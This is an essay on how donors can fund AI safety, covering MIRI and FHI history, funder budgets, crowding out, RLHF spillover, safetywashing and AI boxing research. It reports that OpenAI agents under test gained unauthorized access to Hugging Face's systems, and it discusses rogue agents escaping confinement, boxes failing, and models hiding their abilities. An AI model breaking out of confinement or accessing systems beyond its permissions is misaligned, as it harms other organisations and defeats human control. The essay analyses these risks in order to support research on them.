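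By 2024, MIRI's leaders thought technical researchers were very unlikely to solve the problem in time, and they were mainly trying to persuade governments to stop the race. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public. It became a bestseller, but sales don't show how many officials changed their minds.

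The new strategy is also expensive compared with the SI's work in 2012. Pay made up about two-thirds of MIRI's spending in 2024, and Yudkowsky earned $599,970. MIRI spent almost $5 million more than it took in that year and covered the difference with earlier gifts. Most of those gifts came in 2021, when donors gave it $25.8 million.

Both organisations trained people who later became influential elsewhere. Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human judgements while at OpenAI, and later worked for the US government's AI safety institute. Evan Hubinger worked at MIRI from 2020 to 2022 and then led safety research at Anthropic. Jan Leike worked at FHI before leading safety teams at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Jade Leung helped run an AI governance group that began at FHI, and later became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute.

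These careers are documented, but donors' contribution to them is much harder to establish. Christiano was already a talented mathematician when he came to SI's workshop, and might have worked on AI safety anyway. The case for crediting donors is somewhat stronger for FHI's researchers, because in the mid-2010s very few institutions would pay anyone to study AI safety full time.

FHI's papers cover far more than AI. Its *Archived Papers* lists technical reports on biological security, moral uncertainty and the definition of happiness. It also lists Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argued that advanced AI might consist of many specialised services instead of one powerful agent. This was close to the possibility Karnofsky had accused SI of ignoring.

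### Why FHI closed with money behind it

By July 2022, FHI had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. It closed less than two years later. The Decoder attributes the closure to bureaucratic hurdles, citing the final report by Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI for many years. Oxford's philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising, so new donations couldn't have saved it.

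Sandberg (2024) warned that his history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, was neither complete nor unbiased, so the faculty may have had reasons that he played down. Whatever its reasons, donors had paid for a team that could not hire without a university department's permission. A donor who gives to a university centre today can ask who has the power to freeze its hiring, and whether researchers who leave can take unspent money with them.

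### Who pays for safety now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest private funder of AI safety. In February 2025, it invited researchers to apply for about $40 million in grants over five months, for technical work in 21 areas such as detecting deceptive behaviour in AI models. Its other giving includes a $36 million grant to Redwood Research.

| Funder | Amount announced | Period | What it supports |
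|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | About $40 million for one call for proposals | Five months of 2025 | Technical safety research |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million | 2025 grants | Mostly AI safety and policy groups, with some work on other risks |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Budget advertised in 2025 | Tests of AI models, research and grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | The year from March 2026 | Medical research, help with AI's effects on jobs, protection against harm from AI, and community projects |

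These figures can't simply be added up, because the first covers one round of grants while the British figure covers a whole institute and its staff. The OpenAI Foundation's total commitment of $25 billion is by far the largest, but only part of it is for AI risk, and the Foundation hasn't said how much will go to safety research.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away $41 million that year, less than a hundredth as much. The comparison is rough because OpenAI used some of its computing for safety research and the Fund also supported work on other risks.

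By 2026, the sums on both sides were much larger. METR's $71 million in new commitments would cover about nine hours of the payments Anthropic's contracts require over the following year. But Anthropic needs much of the computing it pays for to serve customers, so the gap in research spending is smaller. AGI firms also fund safety research, but they don't publish enough detail to show how much they spend on it.

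### What another dollar does

Donors can't infer from a large gap in spending how much good the next dollar will do. When Karnofsky asked SI in 2011 whether much more money would let it do much more, its staff said they had no immediate plans for the extra money. At the end of 2012, SI told donors it could hire many qualified researchers if it had the money. A gift intended to expand its research would therefore have been more useful in 2012 than in 2011. After 2020, FHI couldn't hire new researchers however much money it had.

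A safety charity may also be short of people who can supervise others. Suppose an experienced researcher can guide four junior ones. A charity with two experienced researchers can then supervise eight juniors, and a donation that pays for a ninth achieves little. The same money could do more if it trained someone to lead a third team, even though the charity would publish nothing extra for the first year or two.

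Large funders face diminishing returns because they usually fund the best proposals first. If a funder has a hundred good applicants but money for only forty grants, an extra grant pays for the forty-first-best project. The value of a further donation therefore depends on what that project would achieve, not on how well the first forty turned out. If the funder judges proposals well, that project will be only slightly worse than the fortieth. But an outside donor may find a project better than many the funder has supported if the funder judges poorly or rejects some groups for reasons unrelated to quality.

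None of this measures how much risk a grant removes. A malaria charity can compare deaths in villages with and without its nets. Safety donors have only one world to observe, so they can't compare outcomes with and without funding for a research group. They can count papers or see whether firms adopt a new test, but a widely used test may still miss the failure that matters most.

In 2012, SI's *How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction* introduced a series of proposals with cost estimates, so that donors could see how much money each project needed. Donors couldn't tell from the costs alone how much each project would reduce risk.

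### One attempt to estimate the value

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, published *Modeling the impact of AI safety field-building programs*, which estimates how much extra safety research the center's own workshops, prizes and student courses would produce. It measures research in years, adjusted for how productive the researcher was and how relevant the work was to safety.

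The model's inputs include how many people take part, how likely they are to become researchers, and how much more time they spend on safety because of the programme. It also accounts for people who leave the field and work that comes too late. In the model, a cheap social event at a machine learning conference was far more cost-effective than paying a scientist directly. The charity said such results should inform its decisions but not settle them.

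The weakest assumption is how many people change what they work on because of the event. Suppose a workshop for a hundred researchers costs $100,000. If 2% of them each do five years of safety research they would not otherwise have done, the workshop produces ten years of research at $10,000 a year. If only 0.2% do, each year of research costs $100,000. Organisers could survey attendees, but few attendees could say with confidence what they would have done without the workshop.

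Even a perfect version of this model would only estimate years of research. To convert those years into lives saved, a donor needs to know how much an average year of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. That is uncertain, as MIRI's private programme shows. It employed skilled people for years, and by MIRI's own account most of what they tried didn't work. The model is therefore more useful for comparing two workshops with similar participants than for deciding whether AI safety is a better cause than malaria.

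### What a small donor can still fund

In 2012, a few people with ordinary savings could fund a noticeable share of the field. Mihály Bárász was one of the eight donors behind SI's matching challenge and one of the four researchers at its workshop. The full $230,000 SI raised would have covered about thirteen days of MIRI's spending in 2024.

Small donors can now do more good where large funders are slow or unwilling to act. A foundation may spend weeks assessing a grant, so it has little reason to consider a request for $2,000. A donor who knows a capable student can decide after one conversation to pay for a few weeks of research or a trip to a workshop. The donor may be wrong about the student, but the sum is so small that further checks could cost more than they save.

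A donor can also support groups that large funders avoid. PauseAI US can expect little money from Anthropic's shareholders, and some researchers want to criticise charities that Coefficient Giving supports. A critic who depends on a hundred small donors can risk annoying one of them, which a critic with a single large funder may not be able to do. Rejection by large funders doesn't make a group good, though, so the donor still has to find out why it was turned down.

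Evaluators of AI models especially need money from people with no stake in AGI firms. METR is now so well funded that a $1,000 gift would make little difference, but the same gift could help a new group run its first independent test. The donor could ask the group to publish its methods and disclose any payments from AI companies, which would also help later donors judge it.

People who don't have time to investigate can pool their money in a donor lottery. If fifty people each contribute $1,000, a random draw gives one of them the right to recommend where all $50,000 goes. On average, each person still directs $1,000, but only the winner has to do the research, and $50,000 is enough to justify several weeks of it.

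## When safety funding is offset or helps capabilities

A grant can pay for sound research and still reduce risk by less than its size suggests. It may fund work that an AGI firm would have paid for anyway, or work that helps capabilities researchers as much as safety researchers.

### Paying for what a firm would have bought

Crowding out happens when one funder's money causes another to spend less on the same thing. An argument that appeared in 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, applies this idea to AGI firms, starting from their selfish reasons to care about safety. *Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit* (2026) names lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff as the pressures on companies to act. A firm responding to these pressures will fund safety until another dollar spent there earns it no more than a dollar spent elsewhere.

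Suppose a firm earns $2 from each extra dollar it spends on capabilities and 200/*S* dollars from each extra dollar of safety work, where *S* is the amount of safety work available to it, in millions of dollars. The firm funds safety work until the total reaches $100 million, when the return on safety has fallen to $2 as well. Then a donor gives $10 million to a charity that does the same kind of work and publishes the results. If the firm changed nothing, its last safety dollar would earn only $1.82. It does better by cutting its safety budget to $90 million and moving the other $10 million to capabilities, which leaves the total amount of safety work unchanged.

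Few charities do exactly what a firm would have done, so the offset is usually smaller. The percentages below are invented to illustrate how much the offset can vary with the kind of work.

| What a $10 million gift pays for | Fraction the firm would have bought | Cut in the firm's safety budget | Safety work added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models to refuse harmful requests | 90% | $9 million | $1 million |
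| Tools for seeing how models work inside | 50% | $5 million | $5 million |
| Theory that applies only to much stronger systems | 0% | Nothing | $10 million |

The $9 million that the gift frees for capabilities in the first row adds little to what a firm like Anthropic spends on computing. The donor's main loss is the $9 million of safety work that the gift failed to add.

The second part of the 2026 argument is that safety work reduces the fear that motivates it. Alarming incidents make firms, officials and voters demand more safety work. That work prevents further incidents, so people relax and do less. On this view, a donor who helps prevent visible failures in today's models may only be delaying the laws those failures would have prompted.

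This second part is a much weaker guide to giving. An accident helps only if it frightens governments but can still be contained, and nobody can choose its size. President Trump rejected a slowdown even after the Hugging Face attack. Donors who want politicians to see the danger can pay evaluators to demonstrate it in a laboratory.

### Work that firms don't buy

Some safety funding is unlikely to replace a firm's own spending because it pays for work that no firm wants to fund. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) found that corporate research concentrates on aligning and testing models before release and neglects their later effects on users and society, including how persuasive the models are. A donor who pays for a long study of how chatbots change people's beliefs is therefore unlikely to be saving a firm money.

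*When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical safety research would also plausibly not happen without donors, while funding experimental work has a smaller effect because others would do more of it anyway. But firms may ignore a line of research because it is unlikely to work, and MIRI's private research mostly didn't work.

Funding campaigns for stricter laws avoids this kind of crowding out, since no firm will pay a charity to campaign for restrictions on it. Firms can respond by spending more on lobbying, which might cancel or outweigh the donor's gift, though they at least have to spend their own money to do so.

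Funding for independent evaluation can be partly offset. A donor who pays for an independent opinion of a firm's models adds something the firm can't produce itself, however much it spends. But if the evaluator also runs routine tests that the firm would otherwise have run, the firm can save the money it would have spent on them.

### Do firms adjust this smoothly?

Real firms adjust their safety spending less precisely than the one in the example. Managers don't know what their last dollar of safety work earned, because they can't see the lawsuits it prevented. They hire whole teams and are unlikely to dismiss a researcher because a charity published a useful paper. Safety budgets also jump after a scare. Even on the 2026 argument, OpenAI was doing less for safety before the Hugging Face attack than its own interests required. Outside work done during such a lag adds to total safety work.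 If a firm would have done the same work eighteen months later, the donor has brought it forward by eighteen months, which is a lot if AGI is only a few years away.

Outside work can even make a firm spend more on safety. When a charity finds a new way to trick a model into giving dangerous advice, the firm has a reason to pay for a fix it didn't know it needed. In the example, suppose the charity's findings raise the return on safety work from 200/*S* to 240/*S*. The firm now wants $120 million of safety work in total. The donor provides $10 million, so the firm raises its own budget from $100 million to $110 million.

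METR's early work on safety policies probably led AI firms to spend more on safety, because the firms that adopted such policies then needed people to run the tests they had promised. Outsiders can't see the firms' safety budgets, so they can't measure whether donations raise or lower that spending overall. Donations probably do replace some of it, especially for work that improves a product already on sale.

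### How human feedback made chatbots useful

That work is also the most likely to have spillover, which is the unintended help that safety research gives to capabilities research. A model that does what people ask is safer in one sense and also easier to sell.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People look at two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

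1/(1 + e^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))

so an answer with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time. The engineers then train the main model to write answers that get high scores.

Paul Christiano worked on this method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, at first under Dario Amodei. He pursued it because he thought the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI systems all involved learning from people's judgements. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Two months later, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users and called its growth the fastest it could recall for a consumer internet app.

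Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until someone has solved the basic ones. Several more ambitious ideas also need the same techniques, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too difficult to judge alone. He thought that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits, and that other training methods worked nearly as well. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI, including early work on language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and so brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

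Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the much less popular GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for ChatGPT's success | A free, simple chat interface and a better underlying model | RLHF |
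| How much sooner AGI will come because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Would others soon have developed RLHF? | Yes, or something cruder that worked as well | Doubtful, since the people who did it were mostly motivated by safety |

Some evidence bears on the first row. OpenAI trained one version of its model to imitate answers that people rated highly, and the next version with a reward model. In comparisons Christiano had seen, the second was only modestly better. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF may matter less for improving average answers than for preventing the embarrassing ones that stop a company from releasing a product. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, because it repeated itself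 in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

Neither side has clean evidence on whether others would have developed the method. DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, two months before ChatGPT came out. But Geoffrey Irving, one of the leading researchers on Sparrow, had worked on RLHF with Christiano at OpenAI.

Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or made him responsible for speeding up AI, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but timing affects the harm as well as the benefits. If RLHF arrived two years early, safety researchers had two more years to build on it, and so did companies selling chatbots.

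Christiano also conceded that the early start was less useful than he had hoped. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for companies to develop RLHF. Even by Habryka's estimate, though, RLHF brought AGI forward by only a couple of months, perhaps somewhat more. The early start would still have been worthwhile if it saved safety researchers more time than that, but nobody has measured whether it did.

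Spillover could also increase risk without speeding anything up. *When is AI safety research harmful* points out that people are more likely to deploy a system they think is safe. If failures get worse gradually, users will notice the early ones, and any improvement in safety helps. But if a system behaves well until it fails catastrophically, partial safety progress may only give people the confidence to use it.

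In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen (2024) extends the complaint to all technical safety work inside these firms. Ellen argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that looking serious about safety helps a firm recruit idealists and influence politicians. One commenter replied that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, less capable and less worried people will take them. Ellen answered that this considers only one person's decision, and that a whole community refusing together could change how the public sees the firms. The dispute matters to donors who fund the training of safety researchers, because AGI firms hire many of them without paying for that training.

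### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this entanglement in benchmarks, the tests used to compare models. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of tests that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, while a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

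| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in research on supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, used as a measure of alignment | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups in decisions | 0.33 |
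| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and the pursuit of power in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back to them | −0.67 |

Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average. The first four safety tests are therefore at least as good a guide to general capability as a typical capability test. A firm can raise its scores on them by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

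The scoring method alone can create the problem. A weather forecaster who says 90% and is right nine times in ten judges their own reliability as well as one who says 60% and is right six times in ten. But the Brier score, a common measure of the gap between forecasts and results, gives the first an error of 0.09 and the second 0.24. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between better Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure based only on whether confidence matches results.

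These test results don't show that research on truthfulness or ethics speeds up AGI. The safety gain is still real even when the correlation is high, since a model that repeats fewer myths does less damage. But donors have little reason to pay for gains that firms will get by building their next model. The bottom two rows are more promising, because more capable models tend to do worse on those tests. A firm may also lose customers by making its chatbot less flattering. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those of 2026, so anyone choosing a project should measure the correlation again with current models.

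### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first investor

Donors to SI before 2012 may have caused more spillover through its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, than through any of its research. In August 2010, Demis Hassabis gave a talk there about using neuroscience to build AGI. According to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google* (2019), Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the talk was "an alibi" for getting a minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the conference. Hassabis needed an investor for his new company.

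Hassabis got his meeting, and DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. Thiel wasn't looking for a cautious firm to back. At the previous year's Summit, he had said his greatest fear about superintelligent machines was that they would take too long to arrive.

Hassabis refused to be interviewed by Hodson, and most of the 25 people Hodson spoke to were anonymous. But Hassabis later described the meeting to The New York Times. In Business Insider's summary, he caught Thiel's interest at a party at Thiel's house by talking about the balance between the bishop and the knight in chess. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said. Thiel invited him back the next day with his co-founders and later invested about $2.25 million, which matches Hodson's figure at the exchange rate of the time. Hassabis's account confirms the long preparation and the investment, but the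 claim that the talk was a pretext depends on Hodson's sources.

SI's role is easy to exaggerate. A founder willing to prepare for a year might have reached Thiel another way. Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports that Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's investment firm who argued for DeepMind when most investors considered AI a dead end. Thiel was also paying for the conference himself, so a $50 donor to SI had very little to do with the introduction.

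Still, few investors in 2010 would have put money into a company that openly aimed to build AGI, and SI had brought those few together with the people who wanted to build it. Without Thiel, DeepMind would have had to find 70% of its first funding elsewhere. The Summit probably brought that money sooner, and DeepMind's success later helped draw Google and Elon Musk into the race. Probably none of the research SI had done by then had as large an effect on AI, for better or worse.

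### Two questions to ask before giving

A donor can test a proposal by asking who would otherwise do the work, and who gains if it succeeds. The two answers can be combined in a rough formula:

change in safety's lead = (1 − *q*) × (*s* − *c*)

Here *q* is the chance that someone else would do the work about as soon. If the work succeeds, it brings adequate safety forward by *s* months and AGI forward by *c* months. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

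| Proposal | *q* | *s* | *c* | Change in safety's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better way to make chatbots follow instructions | 80% | 3 | 2 | +0.2 months |
| An independent test for models that hide their abilities | 30% | 2 | 0.2 | +1.3 months |
| A conference where AGI start-ups meet investors | 50% | 1 | 3 | −1 month |

If others would certainly have done the work, the grant does neither good nor harm. Otherwise, its effect depends on whether it speeds up safety more than capabilities, and a highly original project can do the most damage. The formula ignores that a firm developing a method for its products may leave out the parts that matter only for safety. A donor can sometimes add those parts even when *q* is high.

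To judge whether a grant would replace company spending, a donor can ask applicants which companies are already working on the problem and whether any has offered to pay for the work. The donor can also check whether the work would mainly help capabilities by asking who would use the results in the first year. If the answer is mainly product teams at AGI firms, the applicant should be able to explain what safety benefit the work offers that those teams wouldn't pay for themselves. If the proposal promises better scores on a safety test, the donor can ask for a comparison between equally capable models, with and without the new method.

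## AI boxing research as something to fund

AI boxing limits what a system can do by confining it to permitted channels, while most other safety research is about what a system tries to do. A bank uses both kinds of protection when it hires honest cashiers and locks the vault.

Muehlhauser's *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012) distinguishes safe AGI research, which tries to design an AGI whose own motivations are good for people, from boxing research, which looks for ways to confine one. Either could succeed if the other failed, because reliable confinement would make an AGI with bad aims much less dangerous, and an AGI with reliably good aims wouldn't need to be confined. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still divides the subject this way. Its *Our priority research areas* invites projects on preventing AI systems from taking dangerous actions even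 if they attempt them, and projects on designing systems that don't attempt them.

Muehlhauser warned that boxing research might be fruitless, because a superintelligence might find a way out of any confinement people could design. Nobody can rule this out in advance, since designers can only close the escape routes they think of, and a much more intelligent system may think of others. If AI systems went from roughly human ability to superintelligence within a few weeks, there would also be little time for a box to be useful. But this concern applies to superintelligence, and AI firms will run many weaker systems first.

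### Paying for a box that will eventually fail

A box that can contain only systems below some level of ability can still give safety researchers time to work on good aims for stronger systems. Muehlhauser also asked whether people could use "caged AGIs" to help develop safe ones. If so, researchers might get more done in that time, though they would have to check any help from a system whose aims they didn't trust.

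The time gained depends on how fast AI improves. As a simplification, treat ability as a single number that doubles every *D* years. If boxing research multiplies the highest level of ability that a box can hold by *m*, then

extra time = *D* × log₂(*m*)

An eightfold improvement in boxing lasts until AI ability has doubled three times. That takes three years if ability doubles every year, but only one year if it doubles every four months. Anything that slows AI progress therefore makes boxing research more valuable.

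The extra time from a better box helps little if nobody uses it. Suppose that when today's boxes stop working, safety researchers will still need three years of work to give AI systems reliably good aims. Without a better box, the world faces three dangerous years. The table shows how many dangerous years remain after a better box fails, if researchers work at full pace from then until they finish.

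| Extra time from the better box | Researchers work at full pace meanwhile | They work at half pace | They stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 dangerous years | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 years | None | 1.5 | 3 |

In the last column, the better box delays the period of danger but doesn't shorten it. That is an extreme case, but a firm that feels safe behind a box has less reason to hurry the research that would make the box unnecessary. A donor who funds boxing should therefore want someone to fund research on good aims too.

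There is also a case for doing this research before anyone needs it. MIRI's *Groundwork AI safety engineering* (2014) gives the example of a computer security problem that researchers studied successfully decades before anyone encountered it in practice. MIRI admitted that it didn't know whether early work on AGI safety would be as productive. One success is also weak evidence of how often such work succeeds, since people tend to forget early research that went wrong. The example was more useful to donors in 2014, when there were no capable agents to confine. Researchers can now test their ideas on real agents, although a box that confines those of 2026 may not work on their successors.

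### When a box makes things worse

A box can increase risk if people trust it too much. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it runs unconfined, so a careful firm leaves it switched off. Researchers then produce a box that the firm believes will remove 95% of the risk, leaving 0.5%, and the firm runs the system. If the box actually removes only 60% of the risk, the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 4%.

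A reckless firm would have run the system anyway, so the same box cuts its risk from 10% to 4%. On these figures, a donor who doesn't know which kind of firm will use the box should expect it to reduce risk only if the firm is more than 40% likely to be reckless.

Competition makes that more likely, because even a fairly careful firm may go ahead when rivals are close behind. Anthropic's pledge to pause, for example, no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead. For firms in that position, the realistic alternative to a mediocre box may be a worse one. The objection is stronger for a firm with a comfortable lead, because it has time to wait.

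A donor can reduce false confidence by paying independent researchers to test how well boxes work. In the example, an accurate test would show the careful firm that the true risk was 4%, and the firm would leave the system off. The reckless firm would still run the system, but no more dangerously than before. Tests can also be wrong, so testers would need to report which kinds of system they tried and how capable those systems were. Otherwise, people might assume that a box that held last year's models would also hold this year's.

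Even an accurate test doesn't fully resolve the objection that boxing lets firms build systems they would otherwise consider too dangerous to run. A firm that can confine one dangerous system at a 0.5% risk of disaster may go on to run twenty, which raises the chance of at least one disaster to almost 10%. Customers will also want those systems to do more, giving the firm a reason to open more channels between them and the outside world. Boxing research is safest when it makes work that would happen anyway less dangerous, rather than prompting firms to start new projects.

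The firm that builds a system may not be the only one running it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, as Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* explains. Those users don't have to box the model, even if the firm that trained it boxed it well.

### What firms will pay for themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested gained unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Firms already had commercial reasons to confine their agents, and those reasons are now stronger. A firm whose agent breaks into another company may face lawsuits, lose customers and become subject to new laws. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic have put pressure on governments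 to regulate AI.

Nvidia responded by forming a security alliance with 36 other technology companies, including Microsoft and SpaceX, whose members can share open models, data and defensive tools. The alliance mainly aims to protect computers against AI-assisted attacks, which is useful but doesn't confine the AI systems themselves. According to Straight Arrow News, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not members, so the alliance leaves out the firms whose frontier agents most need to be well confined.

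A firm has a commercial reason to prevent only the losses it would bear itself. Suppose an AI's escape would do $10 billion of damage, and the firm would have to pay $1 billion of that. A precaution that lowers the chance of an escape by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the firm and $100 million to the world as a whole. If the precaution costs $5 million, the firm should buy it, and a donor who paid for it would mostly be replacing money the firm would have spent. If it costs $30 million, a firm that cares only about profit won't buy it, though the benefit to the world is more than three times the cost. The gap between the firm's losses and the total damage is widest for the worst disasters, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns.

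Donations are therefore least useful for confining the agents that firms already sell. They are better spent on boxes for systems stronger than any now on the market, since a firm may put off that work until it has such a system to sell. Independent tests of boxes are also a good use of donations, because a firm may prefer not to learn, or not to publish, how weak its box is.

OpenAI says outside research is still needed. In February 2026, it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI runs, and said independent teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI gains goodwill by saying this, and it was talking about alignment research in general. Still, the statement fits the incentives, since a firm has little reason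 to pay its own staff for work that doesn't help with its plans, and a small gift to a shared fund costs it almost nothing.

### Who funds it, and how much

No major funder publishes a figure for boxing research alone, so the sums below are upper limits or totals for wider programmes.

The Alignment Project is among the clearest cases of public funding for AI boxing research, because preventing dangerous actions is one of its two stated goals. It has £27 million for 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian governments' AI safety institutes, and several charities. OpenAI's gift of £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total, and OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects are funded.

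UK AISI hasn't said how it divided the money between its two goals. Of the three projects it chose to describe, two aim to make AI systems more trustworthy or predictable. The third, by economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere, applies the theory of rules and incentives to both aligning and controlling AI systems. If these projects are typical, much less than half of the £27 million went to work resembling boxing, but three projects out of sixty are a poor sample.

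The fund received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, so about 40 proposals passed the first assessment and received help from UK AISI's staff but did not get a grant. Some probably deserved to be rejected, but others may have been turned down because the money ran out, and a donor could start by looking at those. The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

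UK AISI also set up a Challenge Fund in 2025, with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for AI security research. Applicants had to propose work that would not happen without the funding, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. A private donor could set the same condition, but should ask for evidence, since every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

In October 2026, Britain announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is nearly twice the institute's advertised annual budget. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that another £40 million will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. The unit will deal with agents that have already escaped, but researchers could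 learn from its investigations which boxes failed.

The extra money for UK AISI is part of a package of about £600 million ($800 million) promised by the British government, most of it for other purposes such as detecting biological threats and backing British companies. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* compares the package with Anthropic's operating expenses last year, which were more than $12 billion, or about fifteen times as much.

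Among charities, Coefficient Giving has funded the work closest to boxing, through its grants to Redwood Research. Redwood is best known for research on "AI control", which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if the systems have bad aims. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended four grants totalling $9.42 million when Redwood was new. It later recommended another $10.7 million over 18 months. These grants were for general support, so Redwood could spend them on any of its work.

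According to Stan, Redwood was one of two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the July incident. Redwood had the staff for this work partly because donors had been funding it since 2021. OpenAI could have hired a commercial security company instead, but few of those had spent years studying AI systems that might work against their users.

Charities' spending on AI safety is rising quickly. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, estimates what the main funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026.

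| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Together these six would go from $535 million to $1.75 billion in 2026. Many of the figures are guesses from public information, some money may be counted twice, and all of them cover AI safety as a whole. If 2% of the 2026 total went to boxing, that would be $35 million, about as much as the whole Alignment Project has had to spend.

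According to Stan, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. That projection covers all causes, but 1% of it would equal what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025.

With this much money on the way, people may be scarcer than grants. Coefficient describes talented people as the bottleneck in *Project Tailwind*, its call for founders of new AI safety organisations. The Alignment Project's 800 applications seem to be evidence against this, but the two can be consistent if plenty of academics have a research project in mind and few people are able and willing to start a lasting institution.

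## Donors who work against each other

Grants for boxing and grants for other safety research can do good at the same time. But when one donor pays to hasten AGI and another pays to slow it down, each undoes some of the other's work.

A reader commenting on *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* thought altruists "should be able to do better than" having some of them fund groups trying to ban AGI while others invest in firms to speed it up, especially if both sides want to reduce existential risk and start from similar beliefs. Both could give to strategy research instead.

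Another reader compared this to the 2004 American presidential election, when a friend insisted that they both spend hours going to vote, though they knew they were voting for opposing candidates. They could have stayed home and each donated the value of those hours to campaign finance reform, which they both supported.

### When two donations cancel out

The friends' case is simple because their votes cancel exactly (if they vote in the same state), they agree on a second choice, and each can trust the other to stay home.

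Investments and campaigns don't cancel out exactly. Buying shares might bring AGI forward by a few minutes, while a campaign for a ban has a tiny chance of delaying it by years. Even if the two effects are equal on average, they won't be equal in practice. Agreeing to fund research instead is also a bigger sacrifice for the investor, who would otherwise still own the shares, than for the campaign donor, whose money would be gone either way. And someone who buys shares to influence a firm, or to have more to give away later, isn't trying to hasten AGI.

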